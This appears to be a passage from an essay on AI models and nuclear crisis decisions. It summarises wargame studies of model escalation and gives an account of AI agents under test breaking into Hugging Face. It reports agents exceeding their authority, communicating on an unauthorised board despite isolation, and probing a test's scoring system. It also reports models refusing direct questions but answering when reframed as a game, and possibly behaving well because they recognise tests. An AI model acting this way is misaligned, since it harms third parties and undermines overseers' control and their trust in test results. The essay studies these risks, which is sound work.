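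Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint when they tested models without a game. They gave eight models 76 descriptions of a crisis, each with a fixed list of possible responses, and varied the country the model was advising. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats of nuclear force were much more common, appearing in about a fifth of some models' answers. The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

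The two studies measure different things, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. But a strong moral constraint against nuclear use should have prevented it in both. The results look more like those of the surveys in which Americans' support for a nuclear strike depended on how useful it seemed.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closer to testing restraint without fear. In its game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them always wins. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so their restraint is unreliable.

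Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show something about language models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons. Private doubts, like those Carter's advisers expressed about launching on warning, rarely appear in the training data.

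Nobody could die in these games, and the models may well have treated them as fiction. A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game is not necessarily ruthless when it controls something real. It may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The more immediate worry is that officials will rely on models for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a tired official might still rely on a model's list of options, which might include a nuclear threat one day and not the next.

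### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could perform cyberattacks. Without anyone's permission, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

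METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring system worked. They were trying to do well in an exercise OpenAI had set them, and went far beyond what OpenAI had allowed. This is good evidence that agents can exceed their authority and cooperate in doing so, but not that they wanted to hurt anyone. A break-in at a software company is also far less serious than an attack that kills thousands.

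Harm may not require hostility, though. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network to complete a task could endanger patients without intending to. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, because it might not recognize its actions as an attack.

The time it took to identify the source of the attack also suggests that such systems would be hard to deter. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, although it was running the test and had the records. A government would find it much harder to trace an attack by an AI system that had hidden the evidence.
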